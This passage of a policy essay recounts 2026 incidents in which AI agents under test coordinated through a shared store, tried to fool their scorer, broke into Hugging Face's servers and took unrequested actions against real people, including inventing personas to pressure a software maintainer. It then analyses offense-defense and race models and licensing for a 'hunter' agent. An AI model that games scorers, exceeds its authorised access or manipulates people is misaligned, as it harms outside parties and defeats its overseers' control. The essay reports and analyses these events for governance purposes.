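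Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had received warnings. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the shared store asking others for a missing file. More notes followed, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company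 made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

A new board appeared the next day. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information.

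Many agents had already worked out how to produce a flag without solving the task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' efforts to look up solutions to their tasks. In either case, the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no apparent interest in harming Hugging Face. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how a flag was obtained.

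On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers through flaws in its software. About 700 took part. Several agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

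By the end the agents had run code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine noise. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It used an open-weight model for this because it could not get commercial ones to process the attack data. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company announced the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

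It is unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction by Hugging Face that puts the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. But many of the agents' test runs, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity had already dropped.

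OpenAI took longer to notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later an alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI. By then, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after it was attacked, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

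OpenAI stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. At first it also blocked all outgoing connections from the research sandboxes. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model mainly responsible.

These agents had gone rogue, but the incident probably falls short of what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, because OpenAI was running the model they relied on and could shut the agents down once it knew about them. A rogue AI running on rented servers under a false name would have been much harder to stop.

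OpenAI describes Hugging Face's systems as "hardened production environments". They were certainly real and professionally run, which makes the incident better evidence than any cyber range. But some users' login details were publicly available. Hugging Face has also since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes any day of the week, which suggests its response that Saturday was too slow.

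### Actions nobody asked for

A smaller incident took place at AISI later the same month, also on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

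GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the actions, both in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about one in five. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer who approved changes, but the volunteer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody at AISI noticed until 28 July, when a monitoring system flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no harm, though AISI admits that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

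The agents' instructions were partly to blame. They listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Some instructions also made a task look impossible by permitted means. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when an agent understood that its targets were real.

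In its result of 28 September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier, less capable OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. The test was run entirely in simulation, so no real system was at risk.

This matters for anyone who wants a hunter/killer AI, because Vermeer requires such a system to stay under human control. It would have to enter the servers a rogue AI was using and leave everyone else's alone. Agents in both July incidents crossed limits of this kind, and some had acknowledged the limit in writing before crossing it.

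### Agents that find and repair flaws

Agents can use the same skills to repair software. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Seven teams built systems to find and fix flaws without human help, and the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. After the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so a company that bought only one should expect less.

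AI companies have built similar tools. In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* described Aardvark, an OpenAI agent that reads a program's code, identifies flaws and proposes patches. Aardvark had already found previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

AISI tested its own defences by sending agents to attack a staging copy of its systems. Every model it used found something worth patching. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event.

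Even the Hugging Face incident led to some repairs. OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the shared software store, about the flaws its agents had found in it. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's next update credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. Other companies use the same product, and those that installed the update became safer.

DARPA's $152 covers a task on a single program, while the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take over Zero Energy covers the capture of a whole network, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A defender may need hundreds of repairs to protect one network, and must test and install each patch before it does any good. No published figure here gives the total cost of that work.

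### Which side gains as both improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that in several kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same probability *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. The expected number of these is 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

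| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

Software is most at risk when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding its flaws. If both are poor at it, attackers find little, and if both are excellent, defenders have already repaired nearly everything. If AI improves everyone's searching, its effect on a program's security depends on how good both sides already are at searching it, which nobody knows for most programs. Zero Energy suggests that defenders are still some way from repairing nearly everything. Specialists designed it and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security, yet the two Astra models found unintended ways through it.

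The outcome also depends on who has the better tools. If the defender finds 90 per cent of 20 flaws and the attacker finds 50 per cent, one usable flaw remains on average. If the percentages are reversed, nine remain. In a 2024 paper, Corsi and his co-authors make a similar but more general point, treating access to an AI system, the safeguards on it and its raw capability as influences on the balance between attackers and defenders.

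The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The calculation also assumes that defenders repair flaws immediately, which is much less realistic. A company that takes a month to install a patch is exposed for a month, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over a network. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and to take offline any old systems they can't patch. Better searching for flaws in code also would not have removed the Hugging Face users' login details from the internet.

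For now, the evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage over the many organisations that patch slowly or don't watch their networks. Organisations that own their machines, patch quickly and have early access to good models may well gain the advantage in the long run. The theory gives a reason to expect this, but tests so far have measured flaws found and repaired, and have not shown that fewer attacks succeed afterwards.

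### Agent against agent

In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven automated systems defended their own software while attacking one another's. But those systems predate today's AI agents. DARPA's later competition had no attackers, and AISI's ranges had no defending agents.

The Hugging Face incident came closest to a real contest between AI systems. AI carried out the attack, and AI also helped detect it and work out what had happened. But Hugging Face's agents were reading logs, and didn't have to pursue an opponent that was watching them and changing its plans. The company's staff shut the intruders out.

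The central claim of the dual-use argument has therefore been tested mainly against ordinary systems, and hardly at all against other strong agents. In these tests and incidents, agents broke into company networks, but none forced another capable agent off a machine the other agent was trying to keep. Agents already have some of the dangerous abilities a hunter would need, but it is still only a prediction that a hunter would provide protection.

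Researchers could test that prediction by putting a defending agent into a range like Zero Energy and counting how often the attacker still wins. They could then try the winning agents on an ordinary network to see how well the skill transfers. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would be a step toward such an experiment. The next version of Zero Energy will have better isolation between its parts and, according to Mathur, will start some attackers outside the network and others inside it.

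## How risk depends on the number of builders

The two incidents of July 2026 began with agents that OpenAI and AISI were testing. If twenty organisations ran tests like these, there would be more chances for one to go badly wrong. This is the simplest argument for having few builders. Suppose each builder has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given period, whether because its agent escapes or because thieves steal it. If failures are independent, the probability that none of the *n* builders causes a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

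If *p* is 2 per cent, a figure made up for illustration, the risk is 2 per cent with one builder, 9.6 per cent with five and 33 per cent with twenty. The risk also grows over time, though more slowly with fewer builders. If the period is a year and nothing else changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 18 per cent with one builder and 64 per cent with five.

Today *n* could be five or about twelve, depending on the test for what counts as a frontier developer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, reports a score of about 490 on a standard index of market concentration, using a generous sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025. Twenty developers of equal size would get about the same score. The right count depends on how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

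### When the most optimistic builder decides

Builders can add to the risk without being careless or selfish. Suppose five companies have each finished a hunter like Warden and must decide whether to release it onto the public internet to chase a rogue AI. All five want what is best for everyone. Releasing it would do more harm than good, but each company has to rely on its own estimate. Four decide against it, but the fifth overestimates the benefits and releases its hunter, so the others' caution doesn't prevent the harm.

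Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one person to cause the harm.

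In their model, each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the project is bad. Each agent then has about a 16 per cent chance of believing it is good. By the same formula as before, the chance that at least one agent believes this is about 50 per cent for four agents and 58 per cent for five. The average estimate in a large group tends to be accurate, but whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the true value as the group grows.

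The agents could pool what they know, or vote. With five agents and the same error rate, a majority would wrongly approve the project only about 3 per cent of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules at a conference the following February.

Agents who can't communicate could still demand stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, an agent would proceed on any estimate above zero if no one else could act. It should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if one other agent could also act, and above 1 if three others could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not an inherent flaw of collective action, because rational agents allow for it. But to set its threshold this way, a company would need to know roughly how many others had a hunter, and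 some of those projects might be secret.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done much good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. Both replies are speculative, but the good done by past dissenters is still weak evidence about whether to release a self-copying agent that nobody can recall.

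The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a project, because the most pessimistic party then decides, as when a single permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. A country that required several agencies to approve every new model unanimously would probably reject some that were worth building.

### What a race does to safety

The companies in the Warden example were trying to do good, but companies that want to win have a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner builds a successful AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster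 with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

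In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Safety falls as the number of teams grows because each team is less likely to win, so the added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by less.

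Knowledge changes the result. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If *e* = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the model gives these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
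| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model assumes that a team can make its AI perfectly safe by choosing to. A team with no rivals would do so and cause no disasters. The model leaves out builders that try hard to make their AI safe and fail, which the first formula includes. The two arguments describe different dangers, and a real builder could face both.

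The warning that knowing about rivals' progress raises risk is less secure than the warning that having more builders does. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the best team always wins and let luck play a part in a race between two states. In their model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost settles the race.

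Rivals who know each other's progress can also react to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the danger whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. The firms always race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm may hold back out of self-interest. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a large lead before the other responds. Builders might therefore be safer if they could see each other's progress, except in a close race where the winner takes nearly everything.

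Experiments with people are scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development in a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This fits the result that weak teams take the risks, though the players' situation was very different from that of a company with billions of dollars at stake.

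### How much the number of rivals matters

More recent models are designed to separate the number of firms from the resources they have. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) keep the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that in a large enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

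In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of labs racing to build frontier AI. In the main scenario, it is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. An extra lab adds no danger of its own in this scenario, so the increase comes entirely from labs speeding up to beat each other. If each lab does add its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

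A shared limit on the pace of research would cut the risk with three labs from 75 to 6 per cent, far more than removing one lab would. But the labs could then spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on making models more capable, which is close to a complete halt. If the limit could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, the risk would be 47 per cent, only slightly lower than with two labs racing freely. All these figures are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't offer it as an estimate.

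Governments may race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, and describes several powers doing so as "global Russian roulette". If three powers each run an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is about 27 per cent. A country that licenses only one builder at home reduces its own contribution to that figure but may not reduce the risk from other countries.

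### A danger that falls as builders increase

Most of these arguments favor a single builder, but a single builder might use its agents to dominate everyone else. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could greatly reduce this danger. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competitors have the expertise and motive to expose each other's malpractice. Competitors also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which makes it harder for any of them to keep the strongest AI for itself.

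Suppose the risk of domination is 10 per cent divided by the number of builders, *n*, and is independent of accidents. The combined risk is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*(1 − 0.1/*n*).

| Builders | Combined risk if *p* = 2% | Combined risk if *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 33.6% | 10.0% |

The safest number of builders is two in the first column and five in the second. The inputs are invented, including the assumption that domination risk falls in proportion to the number of builders, so neither number is a recommendation. The example can show how the safest number changes when the inputs change.

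For small risks, the combined risk with *n* builders is roughly *np* + *d*/*n*, where *p* is the risk from each builder and *d* is the risk of domination with one builder. This is lowest when *n* is near the square root of *d*/*p*. The best number of builders therefore roughly doubles if *p* is four times smaller or *d* is four times larger. If *d* is only 1 per cent and *p* is 2 per cent, one builder is best. People who accept this argument can still disagree about how many builders to allow because they estimate *p* and *d* differently.

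The formula also treats a catastrophe and a seizure of power as equally bad. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than dictatorship would give accidents more weight and prefer fewer builders.

The number of builders may be a poor guide to how widely power is spread. Five companies that collude, or that all take orders from the same president, may be little better than one. If the risk of domination stayed at 10 per cent however many builders there were, the formula would always favour having just one. Forethought expects a single Western project to be more closely tied to the American government than several would be. It calls the overall effect of centralising "very unclear" but guesses that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power. By contrast, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a joint project between countries, though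 concentration of power is among its main concerns. Neither judgement is based on a measured probability.

### Shared flaws and mutual checks

The first formula assumes that builders fail independently. But builders hire each other's staff and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one company's agent may also be in all the others. In AISI's tests in July, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real people and organisations without permission, which suggests that at least some problems are common to the industry.

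Suppose half of each builder's 2 per cent risk comes from a flaw that they all share. The total risk is then about 5.9 per cent with five builders and 19 per cent with twenty, compared with 9.6 and 33 per cent if the risks were independent. If the whole risk came from the shared flaw, the total would be 2 per cent however many builders there were, and closing some of them would not reduce it. A shared failure might also be worse, because nobody would have a sound agent left to help.

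Builders might also stop each other's rogue systems, as LeCun expects good AI to do. If each of the other builders has an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping a rogue system before it causes a catastrophe, and *p* is 2 per cent, the total risk rises from 2 per cent with one builder to about 4 per cent with four or five, then falls to 0.6 per cent with twenty. That would reverse the case for few builders. But if each builder's chance of stopping a rogue system is only 5 per cent, the total risk with twenty builders is 14 per cent.

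Much therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. A builder that tried to stop a rogue system might also do damage itself. Rivals can more easily check each other before a system escapes, for example by testing a competitor's model and publishing the faults they find. They would need access to the model, which they won't have if its owner uses it only in-house.

### Licences that change the risk per builder

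A licence could change the risk from each builder, *p*, as well as the number of builders, *n*. If twenty builders each carry a 2 per cent risk, the total risk is 33 per cent. Cutting the number to five reduces the total to 9.6 per cent, halving each builder's risk instead reduces it to 18 per cent, and doing both reduces it to 4.9 per cent. Twenty builders at 0.5 per cent each would be about as safe as five at 2 per cent, so a regulator able to cut each builder's risk to a quarter would get about the same benefit without closing any of them.

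It is uncertain whether a licence could do that. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Builders may also offset some of the safety benefit by going faster. In one of Gan's scenarios, better safety research would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

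Some restrictions might raise *p*. Dziuda and her co-authors find that when there are few firms, limiting their computing power can leave them with less to spend on safety. They also find that adding a builder can help if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more cautious.

Builders are unlikely to be equally dangerous. If nineteen careful builders each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent and one reckless builder carries a risk of 10 per cent, their combined risk is 11.7 per cent. Shutting down fifteen of the careful builders lowers it only to 10.4 per cent, while shutting down the reckless one alone lowers it to 1.9 per cent. The reckless builder is also the most likely to continue without a licence or move to a country that doesn't require one.

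## How a licence to build would work

To stop a reckless builder, a regulator has to act before the AI system is finished. Fines and lawsuits come afterwards, when the system may already have escaped or a thief may have copied it. A licence to build therefore makes it illegal to train a covered model without permission, even if nothing goes wrong.

In 1552 the English Parliament required alehouse keepers to get licences, to control the "abuses and disorders" on their premises. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, cites this example in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He writes that licensing excludes anyone without a licence and imposes duties on licence holders. For AI, the exclusion would reduce the number of builders, and the duties might reduce the risk from each.

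*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for licensing AI developers. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and that models spread fast. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted them on public websites within a week. The paper proposes a licence to release a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. But it considers licences suitable only for the riskiest work, and says that imposing them on the models of 2023 could be excessive.

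They counted hacking on a catastrophic scale and evading human control among the abilities dangerous enough to justify licences. AI agents have since taken over whole simulated networks and broken into a real company. Neither was a catastrophe, so people can still disagree about whether licences are needed yet.

### From application to release

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the steps of a licensing system, adapting the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. Suppose the company behind Warden wants to train a stronger version. If it plans to use more training compute than a set threshold, it must first apply for a training authorisation. In the application, the company describes the model, gives a timetable and predicts how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, such as the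 protection of the computers that will hold the model's weights.

While the regulator monitors the training, it also draws up a "certification basis" with the company. The regulator lists what the company must demonstrate before release, and the company plans experiments for each item. One item might be that Warden stops within ten seconds of being ordered to. To test this, the company might give the order in the middle of each of a thousand simulated fights.

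Developers commonly save copies of a model partway through training, and Salvador suggests using these to check how predictable the model's progress is. If the company predicted that Warden would solve 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at the halfway point and it solves 70 per cent, the company doesn't understand how fast its model is improving. That would be a good reason to pause, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

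After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If Warden passes, the company receives a deployment card, which sets the conditions for legal use, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. Salvador admits that a company might avoid this process by secretly using the model internally. He also says it is challenging to write a complete list of requirements and design reliable experiments for each one. If the list is flawed, a regulator can approve a dangerous agent even when it enforces every requirement.

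It is unclear who in government could judge the results. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, considers the US Department of Commerce, which has experience with export controls on chips, and the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. A new agency is another option. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, or private auditors called independent verification organisations. Private auditors could probably hire experts more easily than the government, but a developer that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one.

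### Suspension, revocation and appeal

A licence holder would remain under supervision. Anderljung and colleagues would let the regulator demand information, inspect sites and require audits. Companies might also have to report serious accidents. The regulator could publicly name a company that broke the rules, fine it or revoke its licence, as financial regulators can do with banks.

In the United States, the company could challenge the loss of its licence in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that it would often be entitled to a hearing before the licence was revoked. They rely on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault. Courts weigh how much the licence holder stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and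 how much extra safeguards would burden the government. In an emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing, as when it seizes diseased food.

A regulator could reasonably suspend the licence within hours if Warden had just broken into the wrong company's servers, but hardly for a late quarterly report. Mark and Scher also point out that companies would have less to sue over if licences expired unless renewed. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that a state university did not have to explain why it had not renewed a lecturer's one-year contract, because he had no right to the job once the contract ended.

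Revoking a licence may not undo much. After a poisonous medicine went on sale in America in 1937, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down the remaining 234 gallons, though by then more than 100 people had died. Inspectors could not do the same with model weights that a company had published or a thief had copied. Suspending a defensive agent could also leave the hospitals that rely on it unprotected, so the regulator would have to make sure they had a substitute.

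### Hardware, training and release

Smith identifies three points at which a government could require permission, and uses Microsoft and OpenAI as his example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, OpenAI would need one to train a model there, and OpenAI would need another to offer the finished model to customers. A government could also use a single licence with conditions for every stage.

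A hardware licence applies earliest, so the regulator can insist on good security before there is a model to steal. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But a licensed data centre can house a harmless model or a dangerous one, and its owner may not know which. The regulator could also miss a developer that spreads its work over many small sites or trains slowly on a small cluster.

Requiring permission to train a model covers the period when new abilities appear and when someone could steal a partly trained model. It also covers models that the developer never means to sell. It doesn't easily cover later changes, because someone could add tools and memory to an approved model and turn it into a system that hunts for targets without another large training run.

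The regulator has the best evidence when a developer asks permission to release a model, because it can test the finished model. But by then the developer may have been using it for months. A rule on releases would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Smith mentions that a release licence could carry conditions on how the developer had trained the model, but these would not bind a company that didn't plan to release its model.

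A training licence would have covered the Hugging Face attack but might not have prevented it. A regulator that read only a description of OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have approved them, but an inspector who tried to send a message from one sandbox to another might have found the shared software store that the agents used.

### What should bring a developer under the rules

Most licensing proposals start with training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think training compute is a poor guide to danger and is getting worse. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better when it has more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost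 certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a training run uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It crashes, and repeating the lost work takes another 1 × 10^25. A different model has already used 3 × 10^25 to write practice problems for the new one. The total could be from 8 to 12 × 10^25, depending on what the law includes, and 10^26 lies within that range. A company has an incentive to choose the lower figure.

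As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. Raising the threshold would limit that number, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that first worried legislators.

The rules could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. This targets the danger directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan give two reasons for caution. Experts still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, especially in the middle of training. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the rules.

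Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the developer. In their sample wording, the rules cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The regulator can look at everything the company does, including how it vets staff, protects its algorithms and uses models internally. They compare such a company to a bank, where one process failure can suddenly make a safe product risky.

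The table shows how the three triggers would treat some invented developers.

| Developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous in tests | Over $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company training a huge translation model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Large company running hundreds of small hacking agents together | Not covered | Covered, if it tests them | Covered |
| Start-up copying a stronger model's hacking skills into a small one | Not covered | Covered, if it tests it | Not covered |

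A company might try to stay under the spending limit by splitting itself into several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, because courts already recognise such tricks in banking and labour law, and there are few frontier developers to watch. Start-ups are a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the richest companies, and they have no good answer for those other companies. They also don't argue for licences in particular. Crossing their spending limit could trigger anything from a duty to publish safety information to supervision as strict as that of a nuclear power plant.

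A spending trigger would be a sensible start for general-purpose models, because today's frontier developers spend far more than $1 billion a year and could not plausibly deny it. It is less suitable for hunters, which might be cheap to make from an existing model. For those, the law could require a licence based on purpose, covering anyone who sets out to build an agent for breaking into other people's machines, whatever the budget. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggest leaving narrow models that are dangerous by design, such as one that optimises pathogens, to more targeted laws. A purpose test would still miss a general model that happens to be a good hunter.

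### A safety case for a hunter

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could require developers to present one before development begins. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers assess which dangerous abilities a model has and how controllable it is. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can often argue that it isn't capable of much harm. But a hunter must be able to break into defended systems to be useful, so its developer's case has to rest almost entirely on showing that it can be controlled.

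The company would have to show that Warden attacks only the right targets and not, for example, a neighbouring hospital. It would also have to show that Warden stops when told to, even when its attack is succeeding, and doesn't copy itself to places its operators can't reach. Because Warden would obey a thief as readily as its operators, the company would have to show how it would deal with the risk of theft. It would also have to explain who may give Warden orders and who can refuse them, which testing the software can't show.

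Testing for control takes many runs. If Warden stays within its limits in all 12 runs of a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even a rate of one in 1,000 might be too high. If the owner sends out 1,000 copies, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent.

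These figures assume that Warden behaves in the real world as it does in tests. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a model can deceive them about its abilities, which would make the test results worthless. The simulated opponents may also be weaker than a real rogue AI. The tests could be dangerous too, since both incidents of July 2026 started with agents under test. A developer would therefore need a convincing safety case for the testing ground before gathering evidence about the hunter.

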